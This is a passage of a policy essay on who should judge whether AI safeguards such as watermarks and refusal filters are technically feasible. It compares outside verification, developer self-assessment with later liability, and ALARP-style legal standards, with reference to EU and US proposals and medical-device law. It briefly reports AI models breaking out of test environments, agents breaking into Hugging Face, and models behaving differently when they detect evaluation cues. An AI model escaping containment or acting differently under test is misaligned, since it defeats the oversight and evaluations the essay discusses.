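This argument applies only when a stronger safeguard costs the developer more than it brings in, which is not always the case. A bank may pay extra for a chatbot that resists manipulation, and a developer with an unusually good watermark gains if the law demands the same of its rivals. For frontier models, the largest cost is probably delay. An October 2026 opinion article on Common Dreams, which opposes Anthropic's planned share offering, puts the company's reported computing commitments at $518 billion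 or more over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The author argues that such contracts discourage any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. A developer with these commitments would find it very expensive to wait three months for a better filter, even if an engineer reported that one was feasible.

### Who has the evidence

Publishing more documents would not put outsiders on an equal footing with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. It therefore calls for third-party audits with deep but secure access to non-public information.

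Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models, warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control (a model acting beyond its developer's control) unless they get deeper access. As an evaluator, Apollo stands to gain from such access, but it is also well placed to know what it cannot check without it.

In a dispute about feasibility, the premise holds only if the evidence exists. If the image company never tried another watermark, it has no test results to hand over, and a verifier would have to run the experiments itself.

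The verifier also has to understand what it receives. A Fortune article (2026) supporting federal legislation on verification concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. It predicts that demand will change this by making verification a field of its own that attracts engineers, security researchers and auditors. Insurers might follow, since they currently have no trusted outside assessment to use in pricing catastrophic risk. All this would take years, and the first verifiers would have to work without it.

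### A limit that the developer sets

Supporters of verification say that when a developer interprets a feasibility qualifier, the law requires only what the developer had already decided to do. The same would happen if a law required factories to cut their emissions as far as their owners thought possible. An owner who had already planned a 10% cut would comply by making it.

Smuha and Yeung make the legal version of this argument in *The European Union's AI Act*, writing that many of the Act's key provisions "delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves without adequate oversight". They trace this to the Act's origins. In June 2019, a Commission expert group, about half of it from industry, recommended that the Commission consider oversight of private-sector AI in advance. (Yeung belonged to the group, and Smuha coordinated it for a time.) The Commission chose to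 build on product-safety law and kept self-assessment in its 2021 proposal.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, went further in December 2022 by proposing that developers judge for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list really is high-risk. The Parliament kept the idea. A developer that concludes its system is not high-risk has no duty under Article 9, so the question of what is technically feasible does not arise.

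The premise is literally false of EU law, because an authority can overrule the developer later, but it becomes true in practice if authorities seldom do so. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, makes this complaint about California, arguing that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments under SB 53 and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources are unlikely to reveal that an engineering estimate was too modest, because the engineers themselves may not know.

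### Harm that nobody can undo

When a chemical plant explodes, victims can claim on liability insurance, bonds or a compensation fund. The Common Dreams article points out that these instruments work only if money can make good the harm afterwards. Nobody can compensate for an existential catastrophe, so the article calls on Congress to license frontier developers. A licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, and the authorities could stop training or deployment regardless of the developer's contracts.

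This argument is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot get them back and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can tighten a filter or withdraw the model within hours, but it cannot retrieve instructions that a user has already obtained.

The case for verifying watermarks before deployment is much weaker. Unmarked images can do serious harm, but mostly one at a time, and an authority that orders a better mark after six months still protects people from later images. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore weakest for marking, where the feasibility qualifier matters most. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk from frontier models, for which the argument is strongest, has no such qualifier.

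Some AI models can cause harm before they are released. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Some models had already broken out of test environments, and a check just before release would have come too late to prevent that. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

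### What supporters want the checker to be able to do

Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie support government checks on companies' claims, which is part of this case, but their summary does not call for mandatory approval before release. It says only that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. They worry that legislating too early will entrench ineffective policies and that waiting will leave society exposed. They therefore value SB 53 largely as a way to gather evidence, and call it a critical first step.

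Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter system in 2025. Their bill would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face daily fines for refusing. With that access, government testers could check whether a safeguard the developer rejected was feasible, but the bill instead directs them to estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

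*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The paper distinguishes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Such an audit could cover a claim of infeasibility if the developer made it formally enough to count as a safety claim.

### Anthropic's draft bill

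Two of the most detailed proposals come from companies they would bind. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that "self-assessment is not enough", and later turned the framework into a draft federal bill. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the bill as an early, private draft that competes with several others.

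The news outlet Politico obtained the text. Going by the accounts in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, it would work like this:

1. The developer tests its frontier models for serious risks, adopts a safety framework and publishes a report on each new model.
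2. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce periodically assess the company and its models. The company may pay them, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.
3. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
4. If the department agrees, it asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. It cannot do so itself, and no other federal agency may step in.
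5. The judge can block the model's release or use if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

The assessments are periodic, so a company could apparently release a model between two of them, which makes the scheme a weaker check before deployment than it first appears. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from its first day. The draft gives that power to a judge, which the framework had listed as one of several ways to prevent overreach.

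Payment is another weak point. Even if the fee is fixed, an evaluator who hopes for a second contract can guess which findings the client would like. Anthropic itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in June, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying them from a common fund.

Under the framework, evaluators would get the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and answers to reasonable questions, and would assess how much risk remains after safeguards. They would not test whether the developer could feasibly have built anything better. In one way this is stricter than a feasibility qualifier, because a judge could suspend a sufficiently dangerous model even if no better safeguard existed. But if a developer left out a cheap safeguard against an attack that would injure 40 people,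 the judge would have no ground to intervene. The scheme does not cover the image company's watermark at all.

CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

### Cost and benefit in the FRONTIER Act

That rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under the bill, licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

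This is in effect a proportionality qualifier that outsiders apply. It doesn't test feasibility, because a very useful model could pass even if its developer had rejected an easy improvement. The weighing also depends on a forecast of the model's benefits, and the developer's forecast will be the most optimistic.

Under the licensing rules, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. It keeps the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. To protect itself, a verifier therefore has to know what better safeguards are available, and it has a reason not to accept too readily a developer's claim that nothing more is feasible.

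### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The companies it supervised would include Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs.

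The body would first set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. Their developers would then submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

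Developers would help design the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own tests later and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. He would update the tests about every three months at first.

Most of this testing measures dangerous capabilities, but Hassabis also wants the assessments to ensure best practices, and his first example is watermarking AI-generated images. His is the only one of these schemes that expressly includes the kind of safeguard at issue in the image company's case. A body that tested every frontier developer's watermark could tell the company which rivals had one that survived cropping, and that comparison would be the evidence the officials lacked that such a watermark was available.

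This has two limits. Thirty days is long enough to attack a watermark but probably too short to develop another one. "Best practice" could also be as circular as the Commission's definition of the state of the art.

A more basic problem with the voluntary phase is that a developer could fail the review and release the model anyway. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities, and fears a "checkbox exercise" without them.

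### The facts on which the case depends

Supporters can be right about the developer's incentives and still be wrong about the remedy. Their case depends on several factual claims:

- Developers, or companies in a similar position, have tended to call safeguards infeasible that later proved feasible. If their estimates were usually sound, the conflict of interest would matter little.
- Outsiders with good access can find out what a developer could have built, as well as how its existing safeguard performs.
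- They can do so in the weeks before a release, and their tests reveal how the model will behave afterwards.
- Enough qualified evaluators exist who do not depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.
- Checks after release come too late to prevent the worst harms. This is more plausible for a published model that can help to make a biological weapon than for a watermark that a developer can replace.

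## The case for leaving the first judgement with the developer

Most prominent opponents of mandatory verification object only to a rule that a company must wait for an outsider's approval before it releases a system. They would let the developer decide what is feasible, release the system and answer for the decision afterwards.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told a Salesforce conference on 15 September 2026 that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one and that AI needs no new laws. According to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026), he reasons that people build AI out of hardware and software and can therefore control it under existing laws. In his view, a company that doubts its product should hold it back, and the market already gives it a reason to.

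Eight days later he softened his position, telling the podcast host Ezra Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors, as Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). He would also accept more regulation of particular products such as self-driving cars, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. His objection is to a general law on AI.

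Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, holds a similar view. He argues that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on its own, and points out that Meta delayed its Muse model without asking rivals to do the same. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice". But Xataka's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes, no necesitamos nuevas regulaciones* notes that he did not endorse the deeper access that Anthropic wants evaluators to have. Without that access, evaluators could hardly check a developer's claim that nothing better is available.

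The White House came closer to rejecting outside checks altogether when it helped to defeat a Utah bill in February. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but not to obtain approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration said it was "categorically opposed". It may have objected mainly to a state making the rules, since President Trump later signed a voluntary accord that provides for external auditors.

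### What only the developer knows

Whether a safeguard is feasible depends on the system it has to work in. A watermarking method that relies on many small generation steps may fail in a model that produces a picture in two or three steps. A filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions may also block half of a pharmacist's ordinary questions. Engineers find this out by trying, and they don't write all of it down. An outsider who works from a checklist could demand a safeguard that ruins the product, or approve a weak one because it looks like other developers' safeguards.

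EU legislators have accepted part of this argument. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the agreed text of the Omnibus. In explaining the ban on non-consensual sexual images, its recitals list possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to detecting abuse by users, and call for measures that are "reasonable for the specific AI system". When users get round a safeguard, the correction a developer must make also depends on how it distributes the system, since a company that has published the weights cannot suspend an abusive user as it could if it ran the model on its own computers.

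The main reply is that the person who knows the facts need not be the one who decides. Judges know less about surgery than surgeons do, but they still rule on surgical negligence after hearing from other surgeons. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. If he is right, much of the evidence exists only in the engineers' memories, but an outsider can still ask them for it.

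Questioning the engineers has limits, because they work for the developer and the outsider has to know what to ask. But the developer's knowledge matters less when rivals with similar systems already use a better safeguard.

### Delay and the burden on small firms

While an approval is pending, nobody can use the product, which may include people who would benefit from it, such as patients waiting for a better diagnostic tool. Approval can also delay safety improvements if a developer has to wait for it before tightening a refusal filter. A sensible law would exempt urgent fixes, but someone would then have to decide which changes qualify.

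US export controls forced Anthropic to halt customers' access to two models on 12 June, and the company restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Although this was not a safety review, one that took as long would have kept the models from customers for the same 19 days. The outline that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November includes a possible longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

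Small firms suffer most because much of the cost of an approval is fixed. A company of ten people needs roughly the same tests and paperwork as a company of ten thousand, but has fewer sales to pay for them. The Council's text says that firms which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business face similar administrative problems, and extends some of the Act's relief to them.

The same text contains the best evidence for the argument about delay. It acknowledges that late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment had made the burden "heavier than expected". The EU had to postpone these rules even though most developers of high-risk systems would have assessed themselves. If every developer had needed a certificate, many would have had nowhere to get one. But this argument loses force once the standards and the certifiers exist.

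American trade groups make a related complaint about conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a group representing technology companies, told a Washington panel in December that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association, on its own assumptions, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate also doesn't cover approval before release, and a single federal approval that replaced the state rules would meet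 Schruers's demand for consistency.

Legislators can answer the small-firm argument by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, sets duties according to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. An exemption works fairly well for frontier models, which only very large companies can afford to train, although a start-up that builds on such a model still has to wait for the model's release. It works less well for the EU's high-risk systems, because five people can build software that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers, and exempting them would leave the applicants unprotected.

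### The risks of giving outsiders access

Checking feasibility may require the material that a developer has most reason to guard. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A description of how a refusal filter works helps people evade it. Many watermarks depend on a secret key, and anyone with the key can practise removing the watermark in private or add it to genuine photographs to discredit them.

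Testing a dangerous model is also risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and Huang told Klein that containment was one of the two engineering problems behind the incident. If evaluators ran such models in their own laboratories, each would need isolation that OpenAI failed to achieve.

Outsiders can avoid some of these dangers by testing on the developer's premises. The weights then stay with the developer, and the evaluators can work under the same security rules as staff. Amodei's outline has independent evaluators embedded in companies with "employee-like access". Like any engineer there, they could still leak what they learn.

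Chiodo warned, however, that on-site evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would replace people who have just learned how the system works.

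What the evaluator may publish is harder to settle. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not suppress a finding because it was unfavourable, but he reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Claims of infeasibility often rest on failed experiments, which a company can easily call proprietary. The public might then learn that the evaluator accepted the claim, but not why. A government inspector bound to secrecy could at least read the full report.

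None of this justifies refusing a simple test of how often a watermark survives cropping, because the company can keep the key.

### Certificates that mislead

A certificate based on a poor test may do harm by weakening the checks that follow release. Krywko found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and some models behave differently depending on cues about who is talking to them. Suppose a verifier spends three weeks on a refusal filter and certifies that nothing better is feasible. Customers may stop taking their own precautions, and officials may turn to other cases. If the filter then fails, the developer can tell the court that it satisfied the examiner the law required.

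The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose guidance is usually voluntary. Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors these standards because the agency keeps revising its guidance with industry, whereas a mandate for deployment may prove rigid. Ben Lorica, a data scientist wary of new AI rules, raises a more basic difficulty with a proposal to evaluate models before companies use them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough (Lorica 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

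Those questions are just as hard for the developer to answer. It has to use the same immature tests, and it has a stake in the result. If three weeks of outside testing cannot establish that no better filter is feasible, neither can three weeks of testing by the developer. A verifier could reduce the danger by certifying only a narrower claim, such as that a watermark survived five named edits on a given date, without certifying whether a stronger watermark exists.

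Large companies may also write the test to suit themselves. A developer could persuade the verifying body to require a watermark on which it holds the patent, or to set a low standard that nobody asks it to exceed. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that policymakers should consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He has his own interest, because Nvidia sells chips to developers and backs open-weight models, which approval rules could severely affect.

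Anthropic's draft federal bill is some evidence for the worry. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

But companies can also capture a system of checks after sale, by shaping the technical standards that inspectors apply. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep developers from dominating the bodies that write the tests, whenever the testing happens.

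### How judgement after release would work

Under the alternative, the image company would first write a feasibility file listing the watermarks it considered, the tests it ran, the results, and its reasons for rejecting each stronger method. It would date the file before release, so that it could not invent better reasons once a dispute began. After release it would report serious failures, such as a tool that strips its mark from thousands of pictures. Inspectors could then read the file, question the engineers and repeat the tests, as the AI Office already can in some cases. If the file was false, or a competent developer would have found a better method, the company would have to improve the watermark and pay a penalty.

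AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois that include parts of this. The Utah bill would also have let whistleblowers sue, which matters here because the witness an inspector most needs is an engineer who saw the company shelve a better watermark.

If a company must record every promising experiment in a feasibility file, it may prefer not to run any. The law would therefore have to require a reasonable search for better methods as well as an honest record of that search.

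Penalties work only if companies think a fine is likely enough. Suppose a stronger watermark costs €4 million and the fine for leaving it out is €15 million. A company that cares only about money will build the watermark if it puts the chance of a fine above 4/15, or about 27%. If inspections are so rare that the chance is 5%, the fine would have to exceed €80 million.

Liability also lets the people who were harmed challenge the developer's judgement. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, can pay for the damage and can expect the victims to sue. Developers usually do know more, but the other conditions often fail. Somebody deceived by an unmarked picture may never find out which system made it, and will seldom have lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. For watermarks, then, most of the incentive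 to comply has to come from the penalties.

A developer may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage loses at most a tenth of that amount. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a far larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. This would give developers a reason to be careful before a disaster, provided that a smaller accident comes first.

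Huang made an exception. If the labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, he told Klein, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage would be too great. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes the remark at length. A feasibility qualifier would excuse a developer on the grounds that containment was infeasible, whereas Huang would treat that as a reason to stop. But somebody would have to establish the infeasibility before the damage happened, and liability cannot do that because it applies only afterwards.

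### What the case assumes

Much of the case for leaving the first judgement with the developer depends on whether the market rewards safety. Huang says that nobody is pushing the labs to release untested products, but more than 1,300 of their employees have signed a letter saying that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. He estimates that most labs put 80% of their effort into capability, while Nvidia puts about 80% into verification, and he expects the labs to change. Commercial incentives can also fail at companies that mean no harm. In 2024, a faulty product from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of flights.

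The case also needs these claims to be true:

- Outsiders who can question the engineers and run experiments would still judge feasibility worse than the developer does, or only slightly better at great expense.
- The benefits lost while a product waits for approval outweigh the harm that a check would prevent.
- Present tests are so unreliable that an outside certificate would mislead people more than the developer's own assurance does.
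- Inspectors look at enough files, soon enough, for a company to expect that they will catch a dishonest one.
- The harm done before they act is small enough to repair or compensate.

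## The case for changing the legal standard

Supporters of verification and defenders of the developer's own judgement disagree about who should apply the words "as far as technically feasible". A third view is that the wording is the main problem. If nobody can say what a test requires, an independent verifier may apply it no better than the developer does.

People who want to change the standard disagree about the direction. Some want the law to recognize explicitly that cost counts and to make companies show how they weighed it. Others want a minimum level of safety that a product must reach, even if no one yet knows how to reach it. If a company claimed that no stronger watermark was feasible for its image generator, the first approach would require figures for what a stronger watermark would cost and what harm it would prevent. Under the second, the claim would not help the company,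 because it could not release the generator if the watermark fell below the minimum.

### Medical devices: a strict test with outside assessors

European medical-device law has already combined a strict test with independent assessment. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", and independent assessors called notified bodies had to approve all but the least risky kinds of device before sale. Manufacturers relied on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, to show that they complied. Those that followed its European edition were presumed to comply.

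The standard was more lenient than the directive. It let manufacturers discard negligible risks and decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. One of its annexes also described reducing risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows manufacturers to consider cost.

A regular review in October 2010 confirmed the standard by a broad majority. The European Commission formally objected to it the following month, and the result was an odd document. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the new European edition, kept the requirements word for word but came with rewritten annexes, which listed seven points on which those requirements deviated from the directive. Three of them concerned when a manufacturer could stop:

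- The directive required risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations", so neither manufacturers nor notified bodies could use ALARP on economic grounds.
- A manufacturer could not apply its own threshold of acceptable risk before it had reduced every risk as far as possible.
- It had to use every type of control (safe design, protective measures and information for users) unless a further one would not improve safety.

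The old edition became obsolete on 31 July 2012, the day the new one replaced it, according to *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), a position paper from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association. BSI, a British notified body, told its clients in a notice also titled *EN ISO 14971:2012* that manufacturers selling outside Europe kept the 2007 version. A company selling the same pump in Munich and Chicago could therefore stop reducing its risks because of cost in Chicago but not in Munich.

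Two years later, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, a working group set up by the notified bodies, tried to explain what the strict test meant in practice. Its *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) described "significant confusion" about "as far as possible". On a strict reading, nobody knew when they had reduced risk enough to sell a product, and patients might lose access to affordable devices. The group also pointed out that the Commission's reading had been open to legal challenge from the start, because the directive's preamble required "reducing" risk to be interpreted in the light of technical and economic considerations, provided that these were compatible with a high level of protection.

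The group's solution was to let the manufacturer treat a risk as acceptable if death or serious harm to health was unlikely. Otherwise the manufacturer had to reduce the risk, but could choose an end-point, for example:

1. the level of safety in a harmonised standard;
2. failing that, the level in another recognised standard or publication;
3. failing that, criteria that the manufacturer set itself, based on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art;
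4. the point at which further measures no longer improve safety.

Only the fourth end-point comes close to the wording of the directive. The group reached the others by assuming that "risk" in the directive meant "unacceptable risk" in the standard. This assumption turned a duty to reduce every risk as far as possible into a duty to reduce unacceptable risks until they were acceptable, and again left manufacturers largely free to decide what "acceptable" meant. The group did insist that manufacturers not trade safety against business interests and that they record their end-points. Assessors were to check this by inspecting the documentation.

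The Commission had not accepted the paper, according to its front page. Twelve of the working group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their associations, including three from Philips Healthcare.

The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation, which replaced the directive, finally defined the phrase. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino illustrate this with ISO's example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power makes it less dangerous, but the manufacturer need not lower it so far that the unit stops working.

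This gave assessors a stopping point based on medical benefit rather than cost. If a safety feature is very expensive but leaves the device working as well as before, the benefit-risk ratio is no reason to leave it out. ISO comes closer to addressing cost in its guidance. It recognises that some measures would make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable, but warns against using this to justify unnecessary risk.

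Practitioners remained unsure whether the standard conflicted with the law. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) printed a webinar question about whether the two still conflicted. BSI replied that the directives and regulations all required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. A few months later, Anastassova (2020) told manufacturers in *How to Approach Risk Management Under ISO and MDR Updates* that the 2019 edition of the standard no longer mentioned ALARP. But a contributor to *14971 and afap*, a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, noted that this edition lists ALARP among the approaches a manufacturer's policy can adopt.

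Anastassova, who worked for the device consultancy StarFish Medical, also advised companies that wanted to track the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document" and keep economics out of the risk analysis. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe this as advice to conceal cost-benefit analyses. Their description is harsher than what she wrote, since an assessor could ask for the other document. But an assessor who reads only the risk file won't learn of any safeguards the company rejected because of their price, and companies very likely do reject some for that reason.

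### What the assessors' difficulties prove

The notified bodies had much of what supporters of verification want for AI. They were separate companies that examined products before sale and could refuse a certificate. But they could not say when a manufacturer had done enough, and their guidance mostly left the manufacturer to decide. An AI verifier with the same powers and an equally vague test could easily do the same, asking the image company for its criteria, checking that the company had followed them, and certifying the watermark.

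The lenient end-points may partly reflect manufacturers' influence and not only the vague wording, since manufacturers pay notified bodies and held two-thirds of the seats in the working group. There is also no evidence in this history that the lenient end-points made devices less safe.

Assessors still use the phrase against manufacturers. *Risk Management for MDR*, a blog post by the consultancy NAMSA, lists "Risks are not reduced as far as possible" among the points that notified bodies raise most often. The post gives no figures, and such a finding could mean either that the assessor knew of a safer design or that the manufacturer had filled in a form badly.

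The dispute was mainly about money and when to stop adding safeguards. Few people doubted that a competent assessor could tell whether a second alarm on a pump would work. The history is therefore a better argument for clarifying the cost rule than for rejecting independent technical checks. AI verifiers would have a harder task, because they would often have to find out whether a better safeguard is possible.

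### Weighing cost in the open

Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude from the medical-device history that companies will weigh costs whatever the law says, so the law should make them do it openly. They take their method from negligence law, where courts in English-speaking countries consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. For instance, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless.

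Under such a test, the image company would have to estimate how many people its fragile watermark leaves open to deception and how badly they might be harmed. It would then weigh that harm against the price of a stronger watermark and the damage that watermark would do to its pictures. Officials could dispute any of these estimates, but they have no number to dispute when the company only claims that nothing stronger is feasible.

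The cost of safeguards also affects people other than the developer, because companies usually pass on at least part of it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that the AI systems that could help most, such as those for medical triage, may also be the riskiest, because mistakes in those settings matter most. An expensive safeguard could keep such a system from patients who would be better off with it.

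They also raise serious objections to their own proposal. A company with a commercial interest will tend to settle doubtful points in favour of spending less. Judges have constitutional authority to weigh costs and benefits in the design of complex products, and even they struggle to do it. An engineer at a recruitment software company has no comparable authority to decide how much unfair treatment job applicants should put up with. A strict phrase such as "as far as possible" also signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness.

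They answer that strict wording only hides the judgement. Under "as far as possible", technical standards and the state of the art determine where risk reduction can stop, and in the device industry "state of the art" seems to mean current good practice. If the practice of leading companies sets the standard, a commercial decision by one of them can lower the legal requirement for the rest. As an example of what could lead to this, they cite a January 2023 *New York Times* report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

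Fraser and Bello y Villarino set two conditions for openly weighing cost against risk. The law must not give the two equal weight, and must resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. Regulators and the people affected must help decide which risks are acceptable. The second condition is hard to meet. They cite a 2023 paper that Christine Galvagna wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She found that civil society groups often lack the money to take part in writing standards, do not qualify for membership or have little influence once they join. She proposed paying individuals to participate and funding a central hub to support them.

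The AI Act does little of this, because its final text dropped both "reasonably" and the involvement of outside experts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would work only if other parts of Article 9 softened it by requiring reasonableness. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise because it includes that requirement.

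### How "as low as reasonably practicable" works

The leading explanation of the test comes from the English case *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board had to keep its roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and it argued that shoring up all of them would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this defence because the question was whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roadway where the miner died.

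Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before any accident and must prove the disproportion. Both rules would help an official facing a developer's claim that a measure is infeasible, because the developer would need to have worked out its reasons before any complaint and would lose if the evidence was inconclusive.

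It is less clear how gross the disproportion must be. Some risk managers accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk grows, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who think this suits AI, where some of the worst harms are very unlikely but enormous.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann argues that the Act already contains the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard. Safety regulators who use ALARP commonly sort risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable only once they meet that standard, and small enough to accept. Teichmann places the AI practices that the Act bans in the first band and high-risk systems in the second, which would require developers of high-risk systems to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next step was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. But the Act does not mention gross disproportion,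 and Article 9(5)(a) does not mention cost. A court might accept his reading, or it might exclude cost, as the Commission did for medical devices.

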